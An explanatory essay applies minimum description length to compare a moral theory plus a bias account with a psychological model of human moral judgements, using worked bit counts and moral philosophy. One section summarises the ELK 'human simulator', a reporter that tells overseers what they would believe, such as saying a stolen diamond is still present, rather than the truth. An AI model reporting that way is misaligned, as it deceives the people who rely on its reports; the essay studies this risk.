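# Minimum description length comparison of a moral theory plus errors with a model of human bias

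## What is being compared, and why measure it in bits?

The minimum description length (MDL) principle is a rule from statistics for choosing between rival explanations of the same data. It selects the explanation that needs the fewest bits in total to state both the explanation and the data with its help. One way to describe human moral judgements is to state a moral theory and then record where people depart from it. Another is to state a psychological model of how people judge, which generates both the judgements that fit the theory and those that depart from it. Which description is shorter depends on how people depart from the theory. The answer bears on what a machine-learning system is likely to learn when it trains on human moral judgements.

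A label is a human judgement, such as "wrong" or "permissible", about a described case. As a running example, suppose some people label twenty cases, and the moral theory (T) is impartial welfare maximisation, under which an act is permissible if no available alternative would produce more total welfare, counting everyone equally, and wrong otherwise. The table shows six of the twenty cases. All are invented, and none has consequences beyond those listed.

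| Case | Verdict of T | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A neighbour poisons a dog because it barks | wrong | wrong |
| A passer-by lets a child drown in order to keep a suit dry | wrong | wrong |
| A driver passes one trapped stranger to reach five others in time; the one dies | permissible | permissible |
| A captain leaves one man in the sea while picking up five; the one drowns | permissible | permissible |
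| A surgeon secretly kills one patient and saves five with the organs | permissible | wrong |
| A bystander pushes a man in front of a runaway trolley, which stops short of five others | permissible | wrong |

In the other fourteen cases the label agrees with T. That leaves two mismatches in twenty, where the label differs from T's verdict. Calling these cases mismatches leaves open whether the label or the verdict is right. A defender of T will say that people made two errors, while someone who thinks killing is worse than letting die will say that T made them. Both can agree that the driver and the surgeon each end up with one dead and five alive, but only the surgeon brings about the death by acting.

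One hypothesis, which involves no psychology, is that the labels are T with even noise. Each label has the same chance of not matching T, here one in ten, so a mismatch is as likely in the surgeon's case as in the poisoned dog's.

A second description of the table adds a bias account, B, to T (T+B). A bias is a pattern of mismatches that one can predict from the case, its wording or the labeller, while noise consists of mismatches that nothing available to the learner predicts. B might be the rule that when someone kills by acting, people label the act wrong even if it saves more lives. T+B reproduces all twenty labels. For the surgeon, T gives "permissible" and B then changes it to "wrong".

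A psychological model (P) predicts the label directly. In one such model, people recoil from the thought of killing by their own act, and they compare numbers of survivors when nothing in the case triggers that recoil. P can include welfare as something people attend to, but no separate part of P works out what T requires. P and T+B give identical labels on these twenty cases, so choosing between them requires comparing how many bits each takes to state.

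### Bits, codes and entropy

A bit is the information in the answer to one yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Without a hypothesis, twenty labels with two possible values each take twenty bits to record.

Messages can be shorter on average when some outcomes are more probable than others. Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* gives a code that writes the first of three symbols as 0, the second as 10 and the third as 11. No codeword begins another, so a receiver can always tell where one stops. This requirement limits how many codewords can be short, because a codeword of L digits rules out every longer string that starts with it. Those strings are a share 2^(−L) of all longer strings, and the shares for all the codewords cannot add up to more than one. The code with the shortest average length gives each outcome a share equal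 to its probability p, so 2^(−L) = p and L = −log₂ p. An outcome of probability one half therefore takes 1 bit, one of probability a quarter takes 2, and one of probability a tenth takes 3.32. Fractional lengths are not a problem, because a sender can encode a long sequence as a single block, and rounding then adds at most one bit to the whole sequence.

Now let mismatches occur at rate p. The average cost per label is the entropy of p:

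H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

At p = 0.1, a mismatch takes 3.32 bits to encode and a match takes 0.152, so the average is 0.1 × 3.32 + 0.9 × 0.152 = 0.469 bits per label. A theory that agrees with nine labels in ten thus reduces the original code length by only a little more than half. Assuming the wrong rate raises the average. A sender who sets the rate at 0.2 when it is really 0.1 uses about 0.522 bits per label.

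### The two-part code

The comparison must count the bits needed to state the theory as well as the bits needed to state the labels given the theory. If it counted only the labels, the best "theory" would be a list of the twenty cases with the right label beside each, which fits perfectly and explains nothing. Grünwald makes the same point with a polynomial of high enough degree, which passes through every point in a sample but predicts new points badly. MDL therefore uses a message in two parts. The first states a hypothesis H and has length L(H). The second states the data D with the help of H and has length L(D|H) = −log₂ P(D|H). The best hypothesis minimizes the sum L(H) + L(D|H). Listing the cases doesn't reduce this sum, because it only moves twenty bits from the second part to the first.

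*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) presents the code as a protocol that suits labelled cases. Alice sends labels to Bob, who already has the inputs. In the moral example, Bob has the twenty case descriptions, so we don't count the bits needed to describe a surgeon or a trolley. We also leave out anything else Alice and Bob share. This will matter for a learner that starts with a rich world model (W), meaning everything it knows about the world, including people, before it sees a label.

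With even noise, the twenty labels take 2 × 3.32 + 18 × 0.152, or about 9.4 bits, on top of L(T) and a few bits for the rate. T+B, with the residual noise set at one per cent, reduces the labels to about 0.3 bits but adds L(B). At twenty labels, the bias account therefore shortens the total description only if it can be stated in roughly nine bits. That is enough to pick one option out of 512, which is tight for a sentence about killing, acting and saving lives. With 2,000 labels in the same proportions, the limit rises to about 909 bits. These totals are illustrations, and the exact length of a list of exceptions needs a more careful formula, but they show why the number of labels matters as much as the hypotheses do.

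The weak point of the method is L(H). A hypothesis that assigns probabilities gives one sensible code for the data, but Grünwald warns that the hypothesis itself can be long under one code and short under another. A language with a single word for "impartial welfare" gives T a short description. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) notes the same freedom for neural networks, where choosing a code over the weights amounts to choosing an inductive bias, and proves that universal two-part codes exist. Such a code does at least as well as any other two-part code, up to an additive constant, which matters much less with a million labels than with twenty. However many labels there are, the parties must fix the code before they see them. Otherwise Alice could let the single digit 1 stand for exactly the labels she got.

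L(H) is especially awkward to write down when the hypothesis is a large neural network, so Yang and colleagues use a second scheme, the prequential code. Alice and Bob start with the same untrained network and the same training procedure. Alice sends a block of labels, both train on it, and she encodes the next block using the predictions of the network they now share. Because Bob trains his own copy, Alice never sends the weights. The total number of bits she sends, minus the number the finished network would have needed for the same labels, serves as L(H).

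### What a shorter code means

Code lengths are probabilities written as negative logarithms. Bayes' theorem makes the posterior probability of a hypothesis given the data, P(H|D), proportional to P(H) × P(D|H). Taking −log₂ of both sides turns the product into the sum L(H) + L(D|H), plus a constant that is the same for every hypothesis. If each hypothesis has prior probability 2^(−L(H)), the one with the shortest total message therefore has the highest posterior probability, and each bit by which its message is shorter than another's doubles the odds in its favor.

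MacKay (2003), in *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor*, works through a case in which both hypotheses fit the data perfectly, as T+B and P do above. The data are the numbers −1, 3, 7, 11. One hypothesis is "add a fixed whole number each time", and the other is a cubic formula with fractional coefficients. MacKay counts how many settings each hypothesis allows and finds that the data have probability 0.0001 under the first and 2.5 × 10⁻¹² under the second, which is about 13.3 bits against 38.5. The gap of 25 bits corresponds to MacKay's odds of forty million to one, and all of it comes from how precisely the cubic's coefficients have to be set.

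MacKay concludes that one can always read MDL as Bayesian model comparison, and sees no advantage in it over working with probabilities directly. Grünwald disagrees. He treats the preference for short descriptions as a strategy for learning from limited data, one that does not assume simple hypotheses are more likely to be true. The strategy remains good even when every candidate is known to be false. For a plain two-part code, both authors would do the same calculation, but MacKay would interpret a 25-bit lead as a measure of how probable a hypothesis is, given a prior, while Grünwald would interpret it as a measure of how much regularity the hypothesis captures in the labels. On either view, the object of study is the labels, and whether a win for T would support moral realism is a further question.

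Grünwald's view also implies that noise depends on the model. In MDL, noise is whatever remains to be encoded once a model is in place, so some of it may always turn out to be pattern under a different model. The surgeon and bystander cases are noise when only T is available, but not once B or P is.

### Rule or human simulator

The comparison matters in practice because developers train AI systems on human judgements. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe the risk with an imaginary security system that guards a diamond. One model predicts what the cameras will show. A second component, the reporter, answers questions about what is happening, and it trains on answers from people who watched the video. Two very different reporters can do well in that training. The direct translator puts what the prediction model has worked out about the world into human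 terms. The human simulator predicts what a person would believe after seeing the same video and actions, and gives that as its answer. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and leaves the camera showing a false picture. Asked whether the diamond is still on its pedestal, the simulator answers yes and the translator answers no, as a table in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* shows.

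Christiano and colleagues chose questions about plain physical facts, which they describe as not philosophically fraught. Moral labels are fraught, so applying their argument here takes some care, but the problem has the same structure. A system that has learned T and a system that has learned to simulate the labellers give the same answer on eighteen of the twenty cases. They differ on the surgeon and the bystander, the two cases that people get wrong if T is right. Christiano and colleagues point out that human mistakes in the training data favour the simulator, which copies them and so achieves a lower loss. However, training loss corresponds only to the second part of the two-part code. The full count also includes the extra bits needed to describe the people being copied.

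It is uncertain whether real training selects solutions by the full count. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) draw on a theory of Bayesian learning that gives each solution a score, where lower is better. The score is roughly n times the solution's average loss plus a complexity term that grows with log n, where n is the number of examples. A simple solution can therefore beat a more accurate one while n is small, but accuracy dominates as n grows. They worry that the simple solution will be the misaligned one. With moral labels, the accurate solution could be the misaligned one instead, if T is the simple solution and the human simulator is the accurate one. They also caution that the usual training method for neural networks does not necessarily find the solutions that this theory ranks best.

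The action/omission pattern appears in current systems. *OMIT the Action* (2026) tested eight language models for omission bias, a preference for inaction even when acting leads to a better outcome. It put each scenario in two framings and counted a bias only when a model chose inaction in both, which excludes models that merely favour one answer word. All eight showed the bias, though its strength varied widely. Results like this cannot distinguish a model that holds something like T+B from one that holds something like P, since both would produce them.

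Philosophers who study AI have drawn a related distinction. UAB Reporter (2026) describes a paper in *Nature* by the philosopher Joshua May, researchers at Google DeepMind and others, which separates moral performance (giving appropriate answers) from moral competence (giving them on the basis of morally relevant considerations). *Discerning What Matters* (2025) argues that existing evaluations conflate predicting human moral judgements with reasoning well about morality. Neither distinction quite matches the one between T and P. A human simulator could give appropriate answers wherever people judge well, and a system that always applied T would still lack moral competence if T tracked the wrong considerations.

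No single paper appears to compare a moral theory, an account of bias and a psychological model by measuring all three in bits against the same human labels. Research on the statistics of code length, human simulators in alignment, and moral judgement has developed mostly separately, so the argument has to combine work from each field. *When to Make Exceptions* (2022) comes close on the psychological side. It examines language models as accounts of how people make exceptions to moral rules, such as the rule against cutting in line, which nearly everyone accepts but will waive for a good enough reason. Its aim is to mimic that flexibility rather than to find the shortest description of it.

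## How many bits does a theory pay for its mismatches?

A mismatch adds bits to the message because Alice has to tell Bob where it is. Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), which founded information theory, explains why with a line that carries 1,000 binary digits a second and gets one in a hundred wrong. The line conveys less than 990 bits of information a second because the receiver doesn't know which ten digits are wrong. If subtracting the errors were enough, a line that got half its digits wrong would still convey 500 bits a second, although the receiver could do as well by tossing a coin. Shannon therefore adds an observer who sees both ends of the line and sends corrections. With one per cent of the digits wrong, the observer needs 81 bits a second to say where the errors are, and no code can do this reliably with fewer.

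T's verdicts are like the received digits. Alice and Bob can both work out what T implies about each case, and because there are only two possible labels, Bob can recover every label once he knows which verdicts to reverse. Encoding the labels given T therefore takes as many bits as locating the mismatches, whether T is wrong or the people are.

### A code for a rule with exceptions

Quinlan and Rivest (1989), in *Inferring Decision Trees Using the Minimum Description Length Principle*, worked out such a code for decision trees, which sort cases into groups by their attributes and give every case in a group the same answer. Like Alice and Bob, their sender and receiver both have a table of objects and attributes, but only the sender's copy has the last column, which gives each object's class. The sender can transmit that column as it stands, or send a rule and then list the exceptions. A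 New York University course page, *Minimum Description Length Learning*, gives a simple example in which a table of animals can omit the colour of every crow if it comes with the rule that all crows are black and a separate list of any exceptions.

Quinlan and Rivest encode the exceptions in two steps. The sender first states k, the number of exceptions among the n cases. If both sides have agreed beforehand that k is at most b, it has b + 1 possible values, so stating it takes log₂(b + 1) bits. The receiver now knows that the exceptions form one of C(n,k) patterns, where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k cases out of n. Picking out the right pattern takes another log₂ C(n,k) bits. The total is

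L(n,k,b) = log₂(b + 1) + log₂ C(n,k)

For the twenty labels with two mismatches, setting b at 20 gives 4.4 + 7.6 = 12.0 bits. This is higher than the earlier figure of 9.4 bits because it includes the bits needed to state the mismatch rate.

Their own example is a table of 14 Saturday mornings, with columns for the outlook, temperature, humidity and wind, and a last column for whether the morning suits some unnamed activity. Nine mornings suit it and five do not. Sending the last column with this code and no rule takes log₂ 15 + log₂ 2002, or 14.87 bits, compared with 14 bits for the raw column. The code saves bits only when exceptions are rare, and here five of the 14 mornings are exceptions.

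Asking about humidity makes the exceptions rarer. Four of the seven humid mornings are unsuitable and six of the seven others are suitable, so the two lists of exceptions together take 11.94 bits. But the sender also has to describe the question and each group's answer. A larger tree that sorts all 14 mornings correctly takes 18.17 bits to describe, plus 5.59 to confirm that no group has exceptions, or about 23.75 in total. Quinlan and Rivest conclude that in so small a table no question saves as many bits as it takes to describe, and that the best prediction for a new morning is "suitable" whatever the weather. A perfect fit to a few moral labels would be just as weak a reason to accept a moral theory or a psychological model.

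In *Coding Decision Trees*, Wallace and Patrick (1993) found an error in how Quinlan and Rivest derived their message lengths, though it does not change which tree is selected. They also shortened the code for trees whose questions have more than two answers and improved the code for the classes at the ends of the branches. In *Learning Logical Rules Using Minimum Message Length*, Sharma, Dumančić and colleagues (2025) follow Wallace and Patrick's message format in a system that learns short logical rules from examples using minimum message length, an explicitly Bayesian relative of MDL. The system's rules have two error rates, one for cases the rule puts in the class and one for cases it leaves out.

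In their worked example, 2 and 5 belong to an unknown class and 3 does not. The candidate rule is that a number belongs if it is prime, which is wrong about 3. Naming "prime" takes only 2 bits, because the sender and receiver already share the concept. The two error rates take 6.5 bits and the number of examples the rule covers takes 3.6, so the hypothesis takes 12.1 bits. The examples take another 5.4 bits, 3.4 for the labels and 2 to specify which numbers are in the sample, for a total of 17.5. In the moral comparison Bob already has the cases, so the 2 bits specifying the sample would not be needed. The remaining 15.5 bits would still be far more than the 3 needed for the raw labels, and the error rates alone take more than three times as many bits as the rule.

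A cruder score adds the number of conditions in a rule to the number of errors it makes. Sharma and colleagues tested this score against their own, which uses exact message lengths, and found no significant difference on 30 standard tasks or when they added random noise. Their own score did better when there were few examples or when nearly all the examples belonged to one class. The details of the code may therefore have little effect on which rule is chosen when the set of labels is large and balanced, but they could decide a comparison on twenty labels.

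### From a list of mismatches to a rate

In an invented set of 1,000 labels, 100 differ from T. With b set at 1,000, stating the number of mismatches takes 9.97 bits and locating them takes 464.4. The total is about 474 bits, or about 4.7 per mismatch, compared with 1,000 bits for the raw labels.

The total is close to n times the entropy of the mismatch rate. Since C(n,k) is n! divided by k!(n − k)!, its logarithm follows from Stirling's approximation, log₂ m! ≈ m log₂ m − m log₂ e. The terms in log₂ e cancel, because k and n − k add up to n, and this leaves

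log₂ C(n,k) ≈ n log₂ n − k log₂ k − (n − k) log₂(n − k) = n·H(k/n)

For 1,000 labels and 100 mismatches, n·H(k/n) is 469 bits, so the full code is 5.4 bits longer. With 100,000 labels and the same rate of mismatch, the difference is only 8.7 bits out of nearly 47,000. It grows by about one bit each time the number of labels quadruples. For large sets of labels, one can ignore the difference and use H(k/n) as the code length per label.

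Quinlan and Rivest describe another code, which they credit to the statistician Jorma Rissanen, in which Alice doesn't state k. She goes through the cases in order, and after t cases with s mismatches both parties set the probability of a mismatch in the next case at (s + 1)/(t + 2). This small prequential code produces a message exactly as long as the two-step code with b = n, so learning the mismatch rate along the way takes as many bits as stating it at the start.

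On these figures, stating T saves bits only when there are enough labels. If T takes 500 bits, T and its mismatches come to 974 bits at 1,000 labels, barely less than the raw labels. Below about 950 labels, sending the labels without a theory takes fewer bits. The threshold is higher if one label is much more common than the other. If 80 per cent of the labels were "wrong", a code with no theory could send them at 0.72 bits each, and T would save bits only above about 2,000 labels.

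Suppose that T's verdict is "permissible" in half of the 1,000 cases, and that all 100 mismatches fall in that half, as both mismatches did in the running example. Alice can send two lists of mismatches, one for each verdict. She needs 9 bits to report that the list for "wrong" is empty, and 365 bits for the "permissible" list. The total falls from 474 bits to 374 because Bob now knows something about where the mismatches are. Using a separate mismatch rate for each verdict already amounts to a very short account of bias, in which people call permissible acts wrong but not the reverse.

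### The most that a predictor can save

Let E be 1 when a label is a mismatch and 0 otherwise, and let X be everything the learner knows about the case, including its wording and who labelled it. A code that ignores X and gives every label the same probability of being a mismatch uses H(E) bits per label.

A predictor that uses X can do better. Consider a group of cases that look alike to the learner. Let q be the share of mismatches in the group, and let r be the probability of a mismatch that the predictor assigns. The average cost per label in the group is

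−q log₂ r − (1 − q) log₂(1 − r)

This is smallest when r = q, where it equals H(q). The average of H(q) over all the groups is the conditional entropy H(E|X), and no predictor can have a lower expected cost. The most that prediction can save per label is therefore

I(E;X) = H(E) − H(E|X)

This quantity is the mutual information between E and X, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) states the same limit for labels in general and notes that the true model reaches it.

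The limit also applies to P, although P predicts labels without working out T's verdicts. X includes the case, which determines T's verdict, so anyone who knows X and can predict the label can also predict whether it will be a mismatch, and vice versa. The label and E therefore have the same conditional entropy given X, and a psychology that leaves T out has the same maximum saving as a bias account that keeps it.

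If the mismatches are even noise, I(E;X) is zero, and every bit that P takes beyond L(T) is wasted, however many labels there are. A learner may still appear to predict the noise. Blier and Ollivier point out that networks can reach perfect training accuracy on randomly assigned labels. But when they measured the full code length, including the weights, the network gave no compression of such labels, because it had only stored them in its weights.

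### The crossover

With n labels, the two totals are as follows, leaving out the few bits needed to state mismatch rates:

T with even noise: L(T) + n·H(E)

P, predicting as well as possible: L(P) + n·H(E|X)

If P is longer than T, it starts behind by L(P) − L(T) bits and gains I(E;X) bits with each label. The totals are equal at

n* = (L(P) − L(T)) / I(E;X)

Below n* the theory with even noise is the shorter description, and above it the psychology is.

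In an invented example, L(T) is 500 bits and L(P) is 1,500. Suppose that one case in five triggers some reaction in people, and that 42 per cent of the labels on these cases are mismatches, against 2 per cent on the rest. The overall mismatch rate is still 10 per cent, so a code that treats mismatches as evenly spread noise uses 0.469 bits per label. A predictor that separates the cases that trigger the reaction from the rest uses H(0.42) = 0.981 bits per label on the first group and H(0.02) = 0.141 on the second, an average of 0.309. This saves about 0.16 bits per label, so n* is the 1,000-bit difference between L(P) and L(T) divided by 0.16, or about 6,300 labels. The way mismatches are spread can change n* a great deal even when their overall rate stays the same.

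P may not predict as well as possible. If it identifies the right fifth of cases but sets the rates at 30 and 5 per cent instead of 42 and 2, the saving drops to 0.136 bits per label and the crossover moves to about 7,300 labels. If it keeps the 42 and 2 per cent but applies the higher rate to a fifth of cases chosen at random, it needs 0.639 bits per label. This is more than evenly spread noise needs, so P falls further behind with every label and there is no crossover. In general, if P uses D more bits per label than the best predictor, the denominator of the formula becomes I(E;X) − D.

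*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines a version of mutual information for predictors with limited abilities. It is the lowest average log loss that a given family of predictors can reach when predicting Y without X, minus the lowest it can reach with X. If the family includes every possible predictor, this equals ordinary mutual information. The paper's main example is an encrypted message, which contains the same information as the plain text but is useless to a reader who can't break the cipher. Decrypting it adds usable information but no Shannon information. The same could happen with a moral case told as a long story. If the story only implies that the surgeon kills by acting, a simple learner may find no pattern in the mismatches, while a learner that can interpret stories finds one. The two learners would then have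 different crossovers on the same labels.

The numerator of the formula also depends on how efficiently one states P. Quinlan and Rivest warn that a wasteful code for rules leads to rules that are too small, while a wasteful code for exceptions leads to rules that are too large. They suspected the first problem on two of their six data sets, where their trees made clearly more errors on new examples than a rival method's. Counting each bit of exceptions twice reduced the error rate from 17.9 to 11.5 per cent on one of these sets and from 20.5 to 13.5 per cent on the other, although they had little theory to justify the change. In the moral comparison, a wasteful language for describing minds would likewise inflate L(P) and keep T ahead for too long.

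With neural networks, the choice of code can affect the description length more than anything else. For CIFAR10, a standard set of 50,000 labelled training images, Blier and Ollivier report that storing a network's weights in the usual 32-bit format takes more than 428 million bits, while the raw labels take 166,000. A prequential code sent the same labels in 45,300 bits, including the extra bits needed while the network was still learning. If P were a network whose weights took 428 million bits to store, the saving of 0.16 bits per label would offset them only after about 2.7 billion labels.

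The formula also assumes that new cases keep arriving. Suppose 5,000 people each label the same twenty cases, which gives 100,000 labels. Alice can then send a separate mismatch rate for each case, using about 150 bits in total. She doesn't need T, since she could instead send the share of "wrong" labels for each case. This table does better than the 500-bit theory and the 1,500-bit psychology on the labels it covers, but it doesn't help predict the labels for a twenty-first case.

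### Adding biases to the theory

So far, the code for T has had to treat mismatches as even noise. T+B drops this restriction. L(B|T) is the number of bits needed to state the biases to someone who already has T. A bias account can refer to T's verdicts without explaining them. For example, one bias might be that people reverse a verdict of "permissible" when someone kills by acting. *Rissanen Data Analysis* (2021) uses a similar setup, in which Alice and Bob both have a function in advance and Alice uses it to encode labels.

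If B captures every pattern in the mismatches, T+B costs H(E|X) per label, exactly as P does. The three totals are then:

| Hypothesis | Bits to state it | Bits per label |
|---|---|---|
| T with even noise | L(T) | H(E) |
| T+B | L(T) + L(B\|T) | H(E\|X) |
| P | L(P) | H(E\|X) |

Continuing the invented example, let L(B|T) be 300 bits, so that T+B takes 800 bits to state against 1,500 for P. The totals in bits are:

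| Number of labels | T with even noise | T+B | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 969 | 1,109 | 1,809 |
| 5,000 | 2,845 | 2,347 | 3,047 |
| 10,000 | 5,190 | 3,894 | 4,594 |
| 100,000 | 47,400 | 31,744 | 32,444 |

T with even noise is the shortest description up to about 1,900 labels. Beyond that, T+B is the shortest, because modeling the biases saves more than the 300 bits it takes to describe them. P becomes shorter than T with even noise at about 6,300 labels, but never shorter than T+B, because both now use the same number of bits per label and P has 700 more bits of fixed length. The shortest description therefore always includes the theory, even though people depart from it predictably and the description has to account for every departure.

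The result would be different if the biases took more bits to describe. With these figures, T+B beats P only if L(B|T) is less than 1,000 bits, the difference between L(P) and L(T). If L(B|T) were 1,200 bits, T+B would take 1,700 bits to state, and P would be the shortest description once the number of labels passed 6,300. Beyond the crossover, the result depends on whether it takes fewer bits to state T and how people depart from it, or to describe how they judge without mentioning T. These round numbers are not estimates of how many bits real theories and psychologies would take.

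B can be built one bias at a time, adding each bias once it saves more bits over all the labels than it takes to describe. Quinlan and Rivest build their trees the same way. At each step they add the question that gives the shortest total, and afterwards they prune any question that doesn't shorten it. Under their code, a new yes-or-no question takes 3 bits plus the bits needed to name the attribute it asks about. If Alice and Bob already shared a list of 1,000 features of moral cases that included "someone kills by acting", naming that feature would take 10 bits. A question that saved 0.16 bits per label would then be worth including after roughly a hundred labels. The figure of 300 bits makes sense only if B's features have to be built from simpler terms.

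Quinlan (1994) reported in *The Minimum Description Length Principle and Categorical Theories* that one common way of applying MDL to theories that give verdicts instead of probabilities can select theories that predict poorly. In *MDL and Categorical Theories (Continued)*, Quinlan (1995) introduced a new encoding scheme that brought a small but useful gain in accuracy across 25 real data sets.

Grünwald and Langford (2004), in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*, proved that the problem can persist however much data there is. They imagine one good rule, which is wrong about, say, 20 per cent of cases, and an endless list of bad rules. Each bad rule is right about every easy case and no better than a coin toss on the hard ones. Some bad rule far enough down the list will happen to fit every label so far. Alice can name it by its position in the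 list, which takes about one bit for each hard case. If slightly under 72 per cent of cases are hard, naming the bad rule takes slightly fewer bits per label than the 0.722 needed to locate the good rule's mismatches. MDL therefore chooses the bad rule, which will be wrong about nearly 36 per cent of new cases, and with more labels it only switches to another bad rule further down the list.

This failure requires an unlimited supply of candidates and mismatches that are not evenly spread across cases, so it can't arise when comparing one T, one B and one P, all fixed before the labels are known. It could affect a learner that searches through an unlimited set of possible biases while its code treats the remaining mismatches as evenly spread noise. Grünwald and Langford note that decision trees usually avoid the problem by having a separate error rate for each group of cases, which makes the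 set of models to choose from much larger.

The 700-bit difference between T+B and P is also less secure than the gap between either of them and T with even noise. Even the universal codes in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* fix the shortest total only up to a constant. Such a code bases length on the function a model computes, so it treats T+B and P, which compute the same function here, as two programs for that function. A different choice of language could erase the difference by adding 700 bits to one program or removing them from the other, and more labels would not restore it. The gap between T with even noise and the other two grows by 0.16 bits with every label, so with enough labels it will exceed any fixed constant.

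## How long is a moral theory, and how long is a model of moral psychology?

The 500 bits for T, 300 for its biases and 1,500 for P were round numbers. Philosophers and psychologists have long argued about what a moral theory or a moral psychology must contain, and their arguments give some idea of which parts would take many bits to describe.

If Alice and Bob share a list of 50,000 English words, each word takes 15.6 bits, so "Maximise total welfare" takes 47 bits, far fewer than 500. But Bob can't apply it until he knows what welfare is, whose welfare counts and which consequences to add up. Ross (1930), in *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, distinguishes utilitarians who think pleasure is the only good from "ideal" utilitarians such as G. E. Moore, who say we should produce as much good as possible but don't reduce good to pleasure. Alice has to tell Bob which of these theories she means,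 and whether the poisoned dog's welfare counts. If it doesn't, under T the neighbour's act is wrong only because of what the dog's owner loses.

Working out an act's consequences takes a great deal of knowledge about the world, but that knowledge isn't part of the moral theory, so it doesn't add to L(T). Ross complains that showing that an act has the best results would require tracing its direct and indirect effects on everyone into an unending future. The labelled cases here also have no consequences beyond those described.

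### Duties and their weights

Ross thought that no single feature makes right acts right. He listed seven prima facie duties, considerations that would settle what to do if nothing else mattered morally. They are keeping promises, repairing past wrongs, returning services, distributing happiness according to merit, doing good, improving oneself and not injuring others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) explains how he cut the list to five by treating justice and self-improvement as parts of the duty to produce as much good as possible. This saves fewer bits than it seems to, because he then needs a list of four goods (pleasure, virtue, knowledge and justice). But the five duties generate many everyday rules. Lying, for example, is wrong because it injures people and because anyone who enters a conversation implicitly promises to speak truthfully.

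The problem arises when duties conflict, as when someone who has promised to meet a friend for coffee passes an accident and could save the victims. Ross thinks it right to help them, but he denies that any general rule fixes how much each duty weighs. He compares the overall verdict to a judgement about the beauty of a poem, which nobody deduces from its particular merits and defects. John Rawls objected that a view of this kind is only half a conception of justice. The objection is decisive for a code, because T has to yield a verdict on every case, and Bob can't decode a label from two duties that point in opposite directions.

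Alice could supply the weights herself. With n labels, the data determine a weight only to within about 1/√n, so stating it more precisely wastes bits. At 10,000 labels, each weight takes about ½ log₂ 10,000, or 6.6 bits. Only the relative weights matter, so five duties need four numbers, or about 27 bits. These figures are illustrations, like the others in this section, but they suggest that fixed weights add little to the length of the theory.

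Ross's weights aren't fixed, however. He agrees that a promise to visit a sick friend binds more than a promise to go to the theatre, an explicit promise more than a casual one, and a recent promise more than an old one. Alice needs about 17 bits to name each such factor from a shared list of 1,000 features and give its strength. Fifty factors would take 830 bits, more than the whole of T in the earlier example. If the weighing follows no pattern that anyone could state, extra clauses won't help, and the labels in conflict cases are noise under this theory.

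A debate between Ross and the ideal utilitarian W. A. Pickard-Cambridge involves the same trade-off between length and fit. Suppose Chuck promises to replace a string on Peter's violin by four o'clock tomorrow, and Peter then falls ill and can never play again. Most people would say that Chuck needn't bother. Utilitarianism already implies this exception, because replacing the string would do no good. Ross has to add that promises should be interpreted with some common sense. But Ross's theory fits people's judgments better when keeping a promise to A would produce 1,000 units of good and breaking it would produce 1,001 for B. The utilitarian has to say that the promise should be broken, and Ross is surely right that few people would say that.

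Ross thought it more important for a theory to fit the facts than to be simple. MDL determines how much better the fit must be to justify a longer theory. When one label in ten is a mismatch, removing a mismatch saves about 3.2 bits, so a 17-bit clause is worth including if it removes at least six.

In the running example, a duty not to injure would remove both mismatches if it weighed more than five times as much as the duty to save a life. The surgeon's act would then be wrong, and the driver's would remain permissible. Alice could instead leave T unchanged and add the same clause to B, as a bias against killing by one's own act. The total code length would hardly change. It can show that the labels contain this pattern, but whether to count the clause as a duty or a bias is an ethical decision.

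### Could there be no short theory at all?

Moral particularists deny that moral principles determine which acts are right. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* uses killing as an example. A rule against killing fails in self-defence, a rule that allows for self-defence fails when the defender overreacts, and the exceptions may go on forever. Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, adds that the same fact can count for an act in one case and against it in another. For example, the fact that a remark would be funny is usually, but not always, a reason to make it.

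Nearly everyone in this debate accepts that two acts can't differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. Some function from descriptions to verdicts must therefore exist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), both sides refuse to call it a principle, partly because it may be "massively disjunctive", a huge list of alternatives with nothing in common. Such a list would be very long. A table with one verdict for each combination of ten yes-or-no features takes 1,024 bits, and a table for twenty features takes over a million. A rule that gives each feature a weight needs only about 66 bits for ten features and 133 for twenty.

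Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, start from how moral judgements change with new information. We hear that someone broke a promise and call it wrong. Then we learn that breaking it saved a life, and call it right. Then we learn that many more people died as a result, and go back to calling it wrong. People can do this with cases they have never met, although they have only seen a finite number of examples. Jackson, Pettit and Smith conclude that the acts we call right must have something in common that we latched on to when we learned the word. Otherwise, they argue, nobody could have learned to apply it to new cases.

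Dancy (1999) argues in *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* that this inference is unsound. He appeals to the psychologist Eleanor Rosch's work on prototypes. We learn "bird" from typical features such as flying and having feathers, and we then recognise a penguin because it has enough of them, even though it can't fly. We might learn "right" in the same way, even if there is no feature that all right acts share.

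Anyone who accepts this prototype account must also accept that people's use of "right" has a compact description, which is most of what matters for a code. A prototype made up of twenty features from the shared list, each with a weight, takes about 330 bits, and a threshold for "enough" takes a few more. This may not look like a moral principle, and Dancy can still deny that morality consists of principles, but the description is short and gives a verdict on new cases.

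A compact description isn't ruled out either if a reason's force varies between situations. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argue that people could acquire moral knowledge across new situations only if a finite number of considerations can serve as reasons, and a finite number of other facts can cancel, enable or alter those reasons in regular ways. For instance, a joke's offensiveness might cancel the reason to tell it, and a sombre mood might strengthen that reason. If ten kinds of reason had three modifiers each, naming the modifiers and their effects would take about 360 bits. Critics reply that even a wise person's moral skill may fail in completely unfamiliar situations, so it need not rest on a complete set of principles.

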